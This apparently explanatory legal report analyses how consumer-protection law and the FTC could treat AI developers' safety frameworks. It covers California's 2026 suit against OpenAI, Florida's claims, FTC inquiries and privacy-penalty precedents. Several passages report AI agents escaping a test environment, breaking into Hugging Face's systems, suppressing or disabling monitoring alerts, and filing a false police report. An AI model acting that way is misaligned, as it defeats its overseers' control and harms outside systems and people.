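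Nobody has yet applied this arithmetic to a safety framework. Suppose 40,000 Californians opened the web page on which Larkfield claimed to monitor every run, and 12 hospitals bought the chatbot because of it. The maximum penalty would be $2,500 if the page counts as one violation, $30,000 if each hospital counts, and $100 million, or 5 percent of Larkfield's annual revenue, if each reader counts. In a 1979 case about newspaper advertisements, a California appeals court favored counting the people who read an advertisement or responded to it by buying, rather than the paper's whole circulation. Under that approach, the maximum would depend largely on Larkfield's web traffic records.

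A judge can set a penalty well below the maximum. The UCL directs courts to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was willful, and the defendant's wealth. The Constitution also prohibits excessive fines. The $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson passed that test partly because it was less than 1 percent of the company's net worth.

### California's suit against OpenAI

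In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's nonprofit and for-profit arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and that its testing is a public nuisance.

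According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments strong enough to contain them. It also said that its experimental sessions were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The state alleges that OpenAI was removing protections from its models during experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

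These assurances differ in how easily a court could find them false. "Robust" monitoring is vague, and OpenAI could defend it by showing it had a serious monitoring program. "Constant oversight" is much closer to Larkfield's "every internal test run," because a single long gap contradicts it. OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring missed some runs. That admission would help the state a great deal if the company was promising full coverage while the gap existed, so the exact wording and date of each assurance will matter.

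The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. A company's policy is not a law, so violating it isn't automatically "unlawful" under the UCL. But the violation can be evidence that a public description of the company's practices was false, and if the policy is part of a frontier AI framework, SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that later parts of the complaint rely on OpenAI's own publications. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI can cite both as evidence of candor, but they do not correct anything it told the public before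 July. A company that learns its monitoring can fail also has less excuse for leaving an old assurance on its website.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the conduct. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, described the money as damages, but the complaint's caption lists civil penalties, which go to public treasuries and not to anyone harmed. The UCL itself lets a court return only money that the defendant took from the people entitled to it. The demand for profits rests on a separate statute, which since 2024 has let the Attorney General seek other unlawful gains as well.

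OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since the incident published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, which the state disputes.

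This reply answers the claim about dangerous testing better than the claim about deception. If every lab struggles to control its agents, a judge might hesitate to call OpenAI's conduct unreasonable. But that shared difficulty doesn't explain why a company would tell the public it had the problem under control, and Pusateri did not address whether the earlier assurances were true.

### Public nuisance

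A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. Polluted water and blocked roads are the traditional examples. Section 3494 of California's Civil Code lets public officials have a nuisance "abated," meaning stopped or cleaned up.

The state doesn't have to prove a false statement to win its nuisance claim, so it could lose on deception and still win an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. But false or misleading promotion can strengthen a nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the liability of three companies for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was harmful. The companies later settled for $305 million to pay for dealing with the paint.

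AI testing is a less natural fit. Lead paint was in many homes, while the best-known intrusion here was into one company's computers. California argues that the danger extends to everyone who depends on an internet-connected computer. Barmann noted that the complaint mentions power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions. The state will have to persuade the court that this risk is substantial now, and the 80 incidents are its best evidence that the July event was not a one-off.

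### Why not use SB 53?

The complaint doesn't mention SB 53 in its caption or introduction. The statute could still be part of the case, because a caption names the laws under which a plaintiff sues and need not list every rule the plaintiff borrows through the word "unlawful." But the introduction describes a case about misleading assurances and dangerous testing, and the state can prove both without SB 53.

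Using general consumer protection law instead of SB 53 has practical advantages. SB 53's main ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk. Many of OpenAI's assurances about secure testing probably relate to that risk, but under SB 53 the state would have to show the connection for each one. It might also have to establish which of OpenAI's documents is legally binding and respond to a good-faith defense.

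The remedies differ even more. SB 53 offers only capped fines. Under the UCL, a judge can order OpenAI to monitor its tests properly or stop describing them the way it does, and can impose thousands of penalties. If Bonta wants to change OpenAI's internal practices, the UCL is much more useful to him. He could still ask the court later for permission to add a claim for SB 53's penalty.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

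Four days before California sued, four nonprofits brought their own UCL case in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX AI companies. They ask only for an injunction, as the title of Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* indicates.

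The nonprofits begin with the Hugging Face intrusion and then list other incidents, including one involving an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. They also quote the developers' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits agree with these warnings and allege that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they predict.

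A company's public warnings of disaster are an awkward basis for a deception claim, because the company has hardly hidden the danger. They fit an unfairness claim better, because a court can weigh the harm against the benefits of continuing with something the company itself describes as potentially catastrophic. OpenAI may use the same warnings to defend itself against California. Bonta can reply that a general warning about AI does not correct a specific false statement about how OpenAI monitors its tests.

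The nonprofits also face an obstacle that the state does not. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public. California voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice.

It can be fairly easy for a customer to show a loss. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers alleged that they had purchased locks because of false "Made in U.S.A." labels. The California Supreme Court held that paying for a product they would not otherwise have bought was a loss, even though the locks worked. A hospital that chose Larkfield because of its monitoring claim could make the same argument, but it would have to show that it relied on the claim. People who use the free version of the chatbot have paid nothing, and most subscribers have never seen the framework.

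An advocacy group usually buys nothing from the company it sues, but it may have spent money in another way. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy that the association considered harmful to doctors and patients. The California Supreme Court held that diverting paid staff time could count as a loss if the organization did so to pursue a mission it already had. Money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count. Public Citizen and the others would therefore need to show costs, such as those of advising their members about runaway agents, and trace them to what each of the five developers did. Otherwise, the court could dismiss the case before considering whether AI development is unfair.

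### What Florida says about OpenAI's safety claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to people who used ChatGPT, including suicides, violence and effects on children. But one of its ten counts alleges that OpenAI violated the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting its commitment to safety and the adequacy of its testing.

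Florida's test for deception resembles California's. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, four times the UCL's, but it applies only to willful violations. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive, even if it did not actually know.

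In part of its claim, Florida challenges OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission." That statement is close to Larkfield's puffery, and a challenge to it alone would probably fail. Florida tries to show that the statement has factual content by citing what it alleges happened inside the company.

One example is OpenAI's promise to give 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on "superalignment," the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Florida alleges that the team received 1 to 2 percent, much of it on the oldest hardware. A percentage is much easier to check than a commitment to safety, but the wording matters. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI could keep that promise while giving the team far less than 20 percent of its total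 computing power in a later year. But it dissolved the team after less than a year, so it would have to show that the computing power went to the same work afterward.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved the 2024 launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week. It alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. OpenAI's preparedness team later acknowledged that the process had been "squeezed." Florida adds that the Preparedness Framework required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI could answer that those requirements did not apply because it had rated GPT-4o as medium risk. The allegation of rushed testing does more to undermine any public statement that OpenAI tests its models thoroughly than to show that it broke the framework.

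Much of this material comes from press reports, and Florida has not yet proved it. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Such an order would harm OpenAI far more than a fine for an inaccurate sentence.

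### Does free speech protect a safety framework?

A framework is speech, so a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects it. OpenAI has already raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow blames what ChatGPT told the gunman (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A consumer protection case about safety claims would instead concern what the company said about itself, where the law is less favorable to the speaker.

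The Constitution does not protect false commercial speech. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court took a broad view of what is commercial. Critics had accused Nike of mistreating workers in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the UCL, alleging that Nike's statements were false. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate about globalization.

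The court ruled against Nike by four votes to three. It considered the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the statements. Nike sold shoes, was addressing actual and potential buyers, and was making factual claims about its own operations that would help sales. The dissenters objected that Nike would face liability for errors while its critics would not. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the issue, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. Proposition 64 would prevent Kasky from suing today because he claimed no loss of his own, but the California ruling on commercial speech still binds the state's lower courts, including the one hearing the OpenAI case.

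Larkfield's sentence about monitoring is a seller's factual claim about its own operations, as Nike's statements were. The case for liability is weaker on audience, because developers write frameworks largely for officials and researchers. Larkfield would face a greater risk of liability if its sales staff sent the framework to hospitals. If Larkfield also argued in the framework that governments should regulate AI, that argument would be political speech, but including it would not protect the factual claim about monitoring.

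Even if a court decided that a framework was not commercial speech, the state could still punish fraud. But it would have to prove that Larkfield knew the sentence was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and it would lose the UCL's greatest advantage, liability for honest mistakes.

Developers have a better free speech argument against laws that force them to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar material. The court rejected California's argument that the reports were factual commercial disclosures. It held that the law made companies express views on controversial subjects, and that X was likely to succeed in its challenge to those provisions. California later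 agreed not to enforce them.

A developer could use that ruling to argue that SB 53, which requires it to explain how it approaches catastrophic risk, is invalid, and that breaching an invalid law cannot be "unlawful" under the UCL. Elon Musk's xAI has already challenged a separate California disclosure law, on training data. It sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The state would likely answer that SB 53 requires a safety plan, much as other laws do of chemical plants, and doesn't make anyone define hate speech or take a side in politics.

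California has a simpler answer to *X Corp.* for the deception claim against OpenAI, because the UCL does not require a company to publish anything. OpenAI issued its first framework in 2023, two years before SB 53 became law, and any assurances it gave beyond what the law required were voluntary. *X Corp.* limits what the state can make a company say, but it does not give a company the right to mislead the public when it chooses to speak.

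## Can the Federal Trade Commission act on a broken safety promise?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against developers anywhere in the country that misstate their safety practices. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," much as California's UCL does. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a hospital that Larkfield misled could complain to the agency but not sue under the Act. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Its main power is to put the company under an order and seek fines each time the company breaks it.

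### The deception test

Congress left the word "deceptive" undefined. The FTC (1983) explained how it interprets the word in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of a House committee, and it still uses that test. A company deceives consumers if:

- it makes a representation, leaves something out or engages in a practice that is likely to mislead them;
- they would be misled even though they were acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
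- the point is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they do about a product or service.

As under the UCL, the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. It also doesn't have to show that most people would be misled by the claim, as long as a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be. If a company addresses a specialized group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. The 1983 statement gives the example of a drug advertisement aimed at doctors.

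The FTC judges a claim by its "net impression," the overall impression an advertisement conveys, including through its format (FTC, 2016). In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed small checks that looked like refunds. Fine print on the back disclosed that cashing the check meant agreeing to pay for internet service. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true. Larkfield would have a similar problem if it advertised that it monitors every test run but explained in a footnote that short runs don't count.

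The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, because a consumer who relies on a false claim is misled whether or not the company meant to mislead. Sayyed (2026), commenting for the think tank TechFreedom, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant. An honest mistake about monitoring would therefore be no defense for Larkfield, since the law on deceptive claims has no equivalent to SB 53's good-faith exception.

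A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, a rule known as the substantiation doctrine. If Larkfield had run no tests before giving its opinion that the remaining risk is low, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive without having to prove that the risk was high.

### Are voluntary pledges enforceable?

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made safety commitments at the White House, which stressed that they were voluntary. Four days later the law firm Kelley Drye published *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), which argued that the FTC could already enforce them. A company that breaks even a voluntary promise to consumers may have deceived them, whether it made the promise in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum.

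Kelley Drye's main precedent was the FTC's enforcement of the Safe Harbor program, under which American companies could receive personal data from Europe if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but the FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply. It has also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own codes.

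The firm acknowledged that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left "wiggle room" in the 2023 commitments. It thought some commitments were specific enough to enforce, such as the one to test for a list of risks both internally and with outsiders. For the vaguer ones, it relied on the net impression standard, under which the FTC considers what an ordinary consumer would take from the text rather than what a contracts lawyer would.

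The principle is sound, but the precedents are easier cases than most involving safety frameworks would be. Many of the Safe Harbor companies had let their certification lapse while continuing to advertise it, which the FTC could check against a list. Whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk is a matter of judgment. Kelley Drye also noted that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested the agency's legal theories.

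Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that the FTC can also enforce the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress reports. President Trump called it "morally binding," and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that falsely announced that it had formed the committee would be an easy target for enforcement.

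### What the FTC has done about false AI claims

The FTC has challenged exaggerated claims about algorithms for more than a decade. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, cites a 2015 case that the FTC settled with sellers of an app that supposedly detected melanoma from photographs of moles.

In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv, which sells AI-powered weapons scanners to schools. Evolv had claimed that its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. In one school, a scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without paying a fine. The order prohibits it from making unsupported claims about the scanners and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts.

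A week later the FTC announced a settlement with IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The company had claimed that its software had no racial or gender bias and that it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for the bias claim and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus software-generated variations of those images. IntelliVision also paid nothing, but it may not make such claims again unless reliable testing supports them.

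The FTC continued to bring these cases after the change of administration in January 2025. That April it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

These claims were mostly about how well a product worked, which an outsider could test by using it. IntelliVision's claim about its training data is closer to a statement in a safety framework because it described what the developer had done internally, which a customer could not have checked by using the software.

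### Would a safety framework meet the test?

The FTC would have to show that Larkfield's framework contained a claim likely to mislead consumers. Larkfield could object that it wrote the document for officials and researchers, but the FTC has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies, which few people read. Businesses and public bodies can also count as consumers in an FTC case, as Evolv's school customers did. The objection would be strongest if Larkfield posted the framework only on a research page and never used it in sales.

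Larkfield would have a stronger argument about materiality. According to the legal treatise *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, the FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. Larkfield's sentence about monitoring is both. But the company can rebut the presumption, for instance with a survey showing that customers choose chatbots by price and quality. Most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to Larkfield, and customers would receive the same chatbot with or without safeguard S.

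But buyers sometimes care about harm to other people. The FTC's guides to environmental marketing cover claims that a company made a product with renewable energy, even though the product would work just as well if the factory had burned coal. Similarly, a hospital might refuse to buy from a developer that took reckless risks. The hospital also benefits from monitoring itself, because a model that escapes Larkfield's control might break into the hospital's network.

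The renewable energy example also helps answer the objection that internal testing isn't part of the product, because a claim about how a company makes something can affect a decision to buy it. The connection is closest when the claim concerns the model on sale, as the promise about safeguard S does. It is weaker for experimental models that Larkfield never releases, which the monitoring sentence also covers. For those models, the FTC would probably have to argue that customers take the claim as evidence of how careful the company is in general.

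Larkfield may have been sincere when it made its promise about safeguard S, but the FTC doesn't need to prove that the company planned to break its word. The 1983 statement includes "failure to perform promised services" among its examples of deceptive practices. If Larkfield left the promise online after releasing a model without the filter, the case would be even simpler, because customers would be reading a false description of the current product.

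Larkfield could instead withdraw the promise before the release. New customers would then have no complaint, but a hospital halfway through a two-year subscription might. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, but it later rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the change to information it had already collected. The FTC alleged that this retroactive change was unfair, and the company settled. No court has extended that reasoning to a safety framework.

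The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) takes a narrower view of the FTC's powers in comments it filed with the agency in 2026. It argues that deception requires a concrete, material misrepresentation, and that the FTC should examine what AI companies say before inferring what consumers expect. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn users that their models' answers may be wrong. Those warnings would help against an allegation that a chatbot was inaccurate, but they don't qualify a statement about monitoring or testing. ICLE accepts that the FTC can base a case on an express claim about a product's policies or capabilities, and Larkfield's sentence about monitoring is such a claim.

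### What the FTC can order

The FTC Act does not authorize fines for most first-time deceptions. Until 2021, the agency often obtained refunds for consumers by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the Act. In *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021), a payday lending business challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not refunds.

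The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower route, Section 19. It must first obtain a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Larkfield's honest mistake about monitoring would probably not meet that standard.

A first offender can be fined if it knew that the FTC had already ruled against the same practice in a case against someone else. Settlements don't count, so the orders against Evolv and IntelliVision would not expose Larkfield to a fine.

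Most companies settle by accepting a consent order, which typically lasts 20 years. The order prohibits the company from repeating the deception and may require it to keep records, submit reports or pay for outside assessments. Breaking the order carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, as of the FTC's January 2025 inflation adjustment, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. If Larkfield were under such an order and left a false claim about monitoring online for 200 days, the maximum penalty would be about $10.6 million, or two days of its revenue. Facebook, Google and Twitter all paid penalties after the FTC accused them of breaking earlier orders.

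An order can also hurt a company more than a fine would. NTIA notes that in some cases involving unlawfully obtained data, the FTC has made companies destroy the algorithms they developed with it. But it is hard to see how a court could justify making Larkfield destroy a leading model over a false sentence about monitoring, because Larkfield did not use that sentence to build the model.

### Current policy on AI

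The FTC's current leadership has been skeptical of some AI cases. In 2024 the agency settled with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chair, dissented. He argued that the FTC should not penalize the developer of a general-purpose tool just because customers might use it to deceive people. In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set aside the settlement order. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency found the original case legally inadequate and an undue burden on AI innovation.

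That decision does little to protect Larkfield, because the Rytr case concerned what customers could do with a tool, and a case over Larkfield's framework would concern the company's own statements. The Workado settlement shows that the same FTC leadership will pursue a false claim about an AI product.

The December 2025 executive order targeting state AI laws also directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when a state requires developers to alter truthful outputs. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) and invited comments until the end of the month. The statement remains a proposal. Its central idea is that a developer may deceive users if it secretly steers a model away from the most accurate answer, for example, to serve an ideological aim. The FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's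 AI law in its announcement and argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict.

The proposal poses little direct threat to SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish safety information and follow their own frameworks. ICLE also disputes the argument about Colorado, saying it knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act.

Parts of the proposal's reasoning would help the FTC in a case about safety claims. The agency treats AI companies' own marketing as evidence of what they have promised, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). It also maintains that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service doesn't correct a prominent claim. Larkfield would have little basis for objecting if the FTC applied the same rules to its sentence about monitoring.

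### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, compulsory requests for evidence similar to subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The inquiry followed several incidents in which unreleased models had broken into websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

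Anthropic disclosed the demand in its IPO prospectus. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the FTC wants material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. On October 26 the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, and that Anthropic had warned investors of significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

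The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, and the reported topics don't include the Responsible Scaling Policy or the Preparedness Framework by name. The inquiry could lead to a case about privacy or the incidents, with no claim that anyone misdescribed a safety practice. But the FTC has asked for marketing materials and records of safeguards and incidents, so its lawyers will be able to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

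## What have technology platforms paid for breaking privacy and security promises?

No AI developer has yet paid a penalty for breaking its safety framework. The best available guide to what a broken safety promise might cost is the many cases against social media and communications companies over their published privacy and security promises. The amounts in those cases range from nothing to $25 billion. The differences have little to do with how bad the deception was, and more to do with whether the company was already under an order and how the court counted violations.

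The table compares each amount with the company's revenue in the previous year. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Only the two New Mexico cases went to a jury; the others ended in settlements.

| Company and year | What it told users | Conduct alleged or found | Legal basis | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Safari's default settings would block its tracking cookies | It got around the block | Breach of 2011 FTC order | $22.5 million | 0.06% |
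| Snapchat, 2014 | Messages would "disappear forever" | Recipients could easily save them | First FTC case | $0 | 0% |
| Facebook, 2019 | Users could control who received their information | It shared the information with apps their friends used | Breach of 2012 FTC order | $5 billion | 9% |
| Zoom, 2021 | Calls had end-to-end encryption | Zoom kept keys that could unlock them | First FTC case | $0 | 0% |
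| Twitter, 2022 | It wanted phone numbers and email addresses for security | It also used them to target advertising | Breach of 2011 FTC order | $150 million | 3% |
| Google, 2022 | Turning off Location History would stop it storing users' movements | Another setting kept storing them | Consumer laws of 40 states | $391.5 million | 0.15% |
| Meta, August 2026 | Its platforms were safe for young people | It hid what it knew about exploitation and mental health | New Mexico consumer law and public nuisance | $942 million; Meta says it will appeal | 0.5% |
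| Meta, October 2026 | It would audit suspicious apps and notify everyone affected | It notified the users of two apps out of thousands | New Mexico consumer law | $25 billion; appeal expected | 12% |

### Fines for breaking an FTC order

Facebook's $5 billion penalty followed the FTC's usual two steps, an order and then a fine for breaking it. The 2012 order prohibited the company from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information. At the time, an app could collect data about its users' friends as well as its users. Facebook disclosed this on its main privacy settings page, but according to the FTC, it removed the disclosure four months after the order became final and kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but it told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing lasted until at least June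 2018. By then the public knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in July 2019, about a month's revenue. Five of the six counts in the complaint rested on the 2012 order (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2019). In the remaining count, the FTC alleged that Facebook had collected phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it also used them for advertising. The FTC charged this as a new deception, which could not have led to a fine by itself. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for nearly the same practice, because the wording of its 2011 order let the FTC charge the practice as a violation.

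Google's penalty was far smaller. Its 2011 FTC order followed complaints about Buzz, a social network built on Gmail users' contacts. Within a year, the FTC accused Google of misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. The resulting $22.5 million penalty was then a record for violating an FTC order, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's revenue.

Even the Facebook figure is weak evidence of what a judge would impose. In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners*, Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) explained why they had voted to settle, over the dissent of the FTC's other two members. They thought a court was highly unlikely to have ordered anything close to $5 billion. The largest civil penalty a court had ever awarded in a litigated FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the television company Dish Network for telemarketing violations, although the theoretical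 maximum in that case was more than $727 billion.

In return for Facebook's payment, the FTC released the company from all claims that it had broken the 2012 order before June 12, 2019, including any that might come to light later. The dissenters objected to this release, and the majority replied that releases are a normal part of settlement negotiations.

### First offences

Snapchat and Zoom had no earlier FTC order, and neither paid the agency anything. Snapchat's main selling point was that messages disappeared, but recipients could save them with widely available apps. Snapchat accepted a 20-year FTC order requiring a privacy program and outside assessments, and paid Maryland $100,000 in a separate settlement.

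Zoom's case is the closest of these to Larkfield's claim that it monitors every internal test run. Since at least 2016, Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the people on a call hold the keys to it. But Zoom also held keys that could have given it access to the calls. Customers could not have discovered this by using the product, just as a hospital cannot see Larkfield's monitoring software. Journalists at *The Intercept* reported that the claim was false in March 2020, when the pandemic had sent hundreds of millions of people to Zoom.

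Zoom paid nothing under its FTC settlement, which required a security program and an independent assessment every two years. Two commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement gave customers no refunds. Zoom later paid $85 million, about 3 percent of a year's revenue, to settle private lawsuits.

### What states have won

Many states can fine a company for its first deception. In the Google location case, 40 of them shared $391.5 million, an average of just under $10 million each. Texas had sued Google separately and settled for $1.375 billion in 2025, though its case also covered private browsing and biometric data.

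*The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026) found that Meta had agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459.3 million over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, again a little under $10 million each. The terms were part of an August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.1 billion over harm to children. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* reports that the deal came during a trial about whether Meta had hidden or downplayed that harm.

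New Mexico sued Meta on its own over child safety and won both a deception claim before a jury and a public nuisance claim before a judge. The case resembles California's suit against OpenAI, which also combines these two types of claim.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The jury considered specific statements about platform safety by Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's global safety head Antigone Davis. It also considered what Meta had left out, such as its trouble keeping children under 13 off its platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026).

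New Mexico law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the penalty depended on how many violations the jury counted. The judge told jurors to decide how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The state proposed counting all 207,800 monthly teenage users in New Mexico, which would have produced a penalty of more than $2 billion. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the jury chose 37,500 users and counted two violations for each. One juror told reporters that the number was a compromise. At the maximum rate, the penalty came to $375 million.

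In August the judge found that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million toward repairing the harm, more than it was ordered to pay for the false statements. Meta said it would appeal (Fortune, 2026).

### How the $25 billion judgment came about

New Mexico's other case concerned privacy and Facebook's internal policies. In September 2026 a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading. The statements covered users' control of their data, misinformation, hate speech, equal enforcement of Facebook's rules, and its response to Cambridge Analytica. Statements about that response accounted for the most violations, more than 18.1 million, according to *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026). Facebook had promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data, and tell everyone affected.

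This jury counted a violation for each person in New Mexico who might have seen each statement, for a total of 43.9 million. That averages about 1.7 million people per statement, in a state of 2.1 million.

Judge Francis Mathew concluded that the maximum of $5,000 per violation was justified, which came to $219.5 billion, but he cut the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), he found that Facebook had kept making its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion. Interest of 15 percent a year adds about $10.3 million a day until Meta pays.

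Meta will probably not pay all of this. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the weakest point was counting violations without proof that a particular person saw a statement or relied on it. Eric Goldman, another law professor, thought the calculation counted the same people repeatedly. Meta can also argue that the penalty is unconstitutionally excessive. But Daryl Lim of Penn State noted that the law provides for a penalty for each willful violation, so size alone doesn't invalidate the award.

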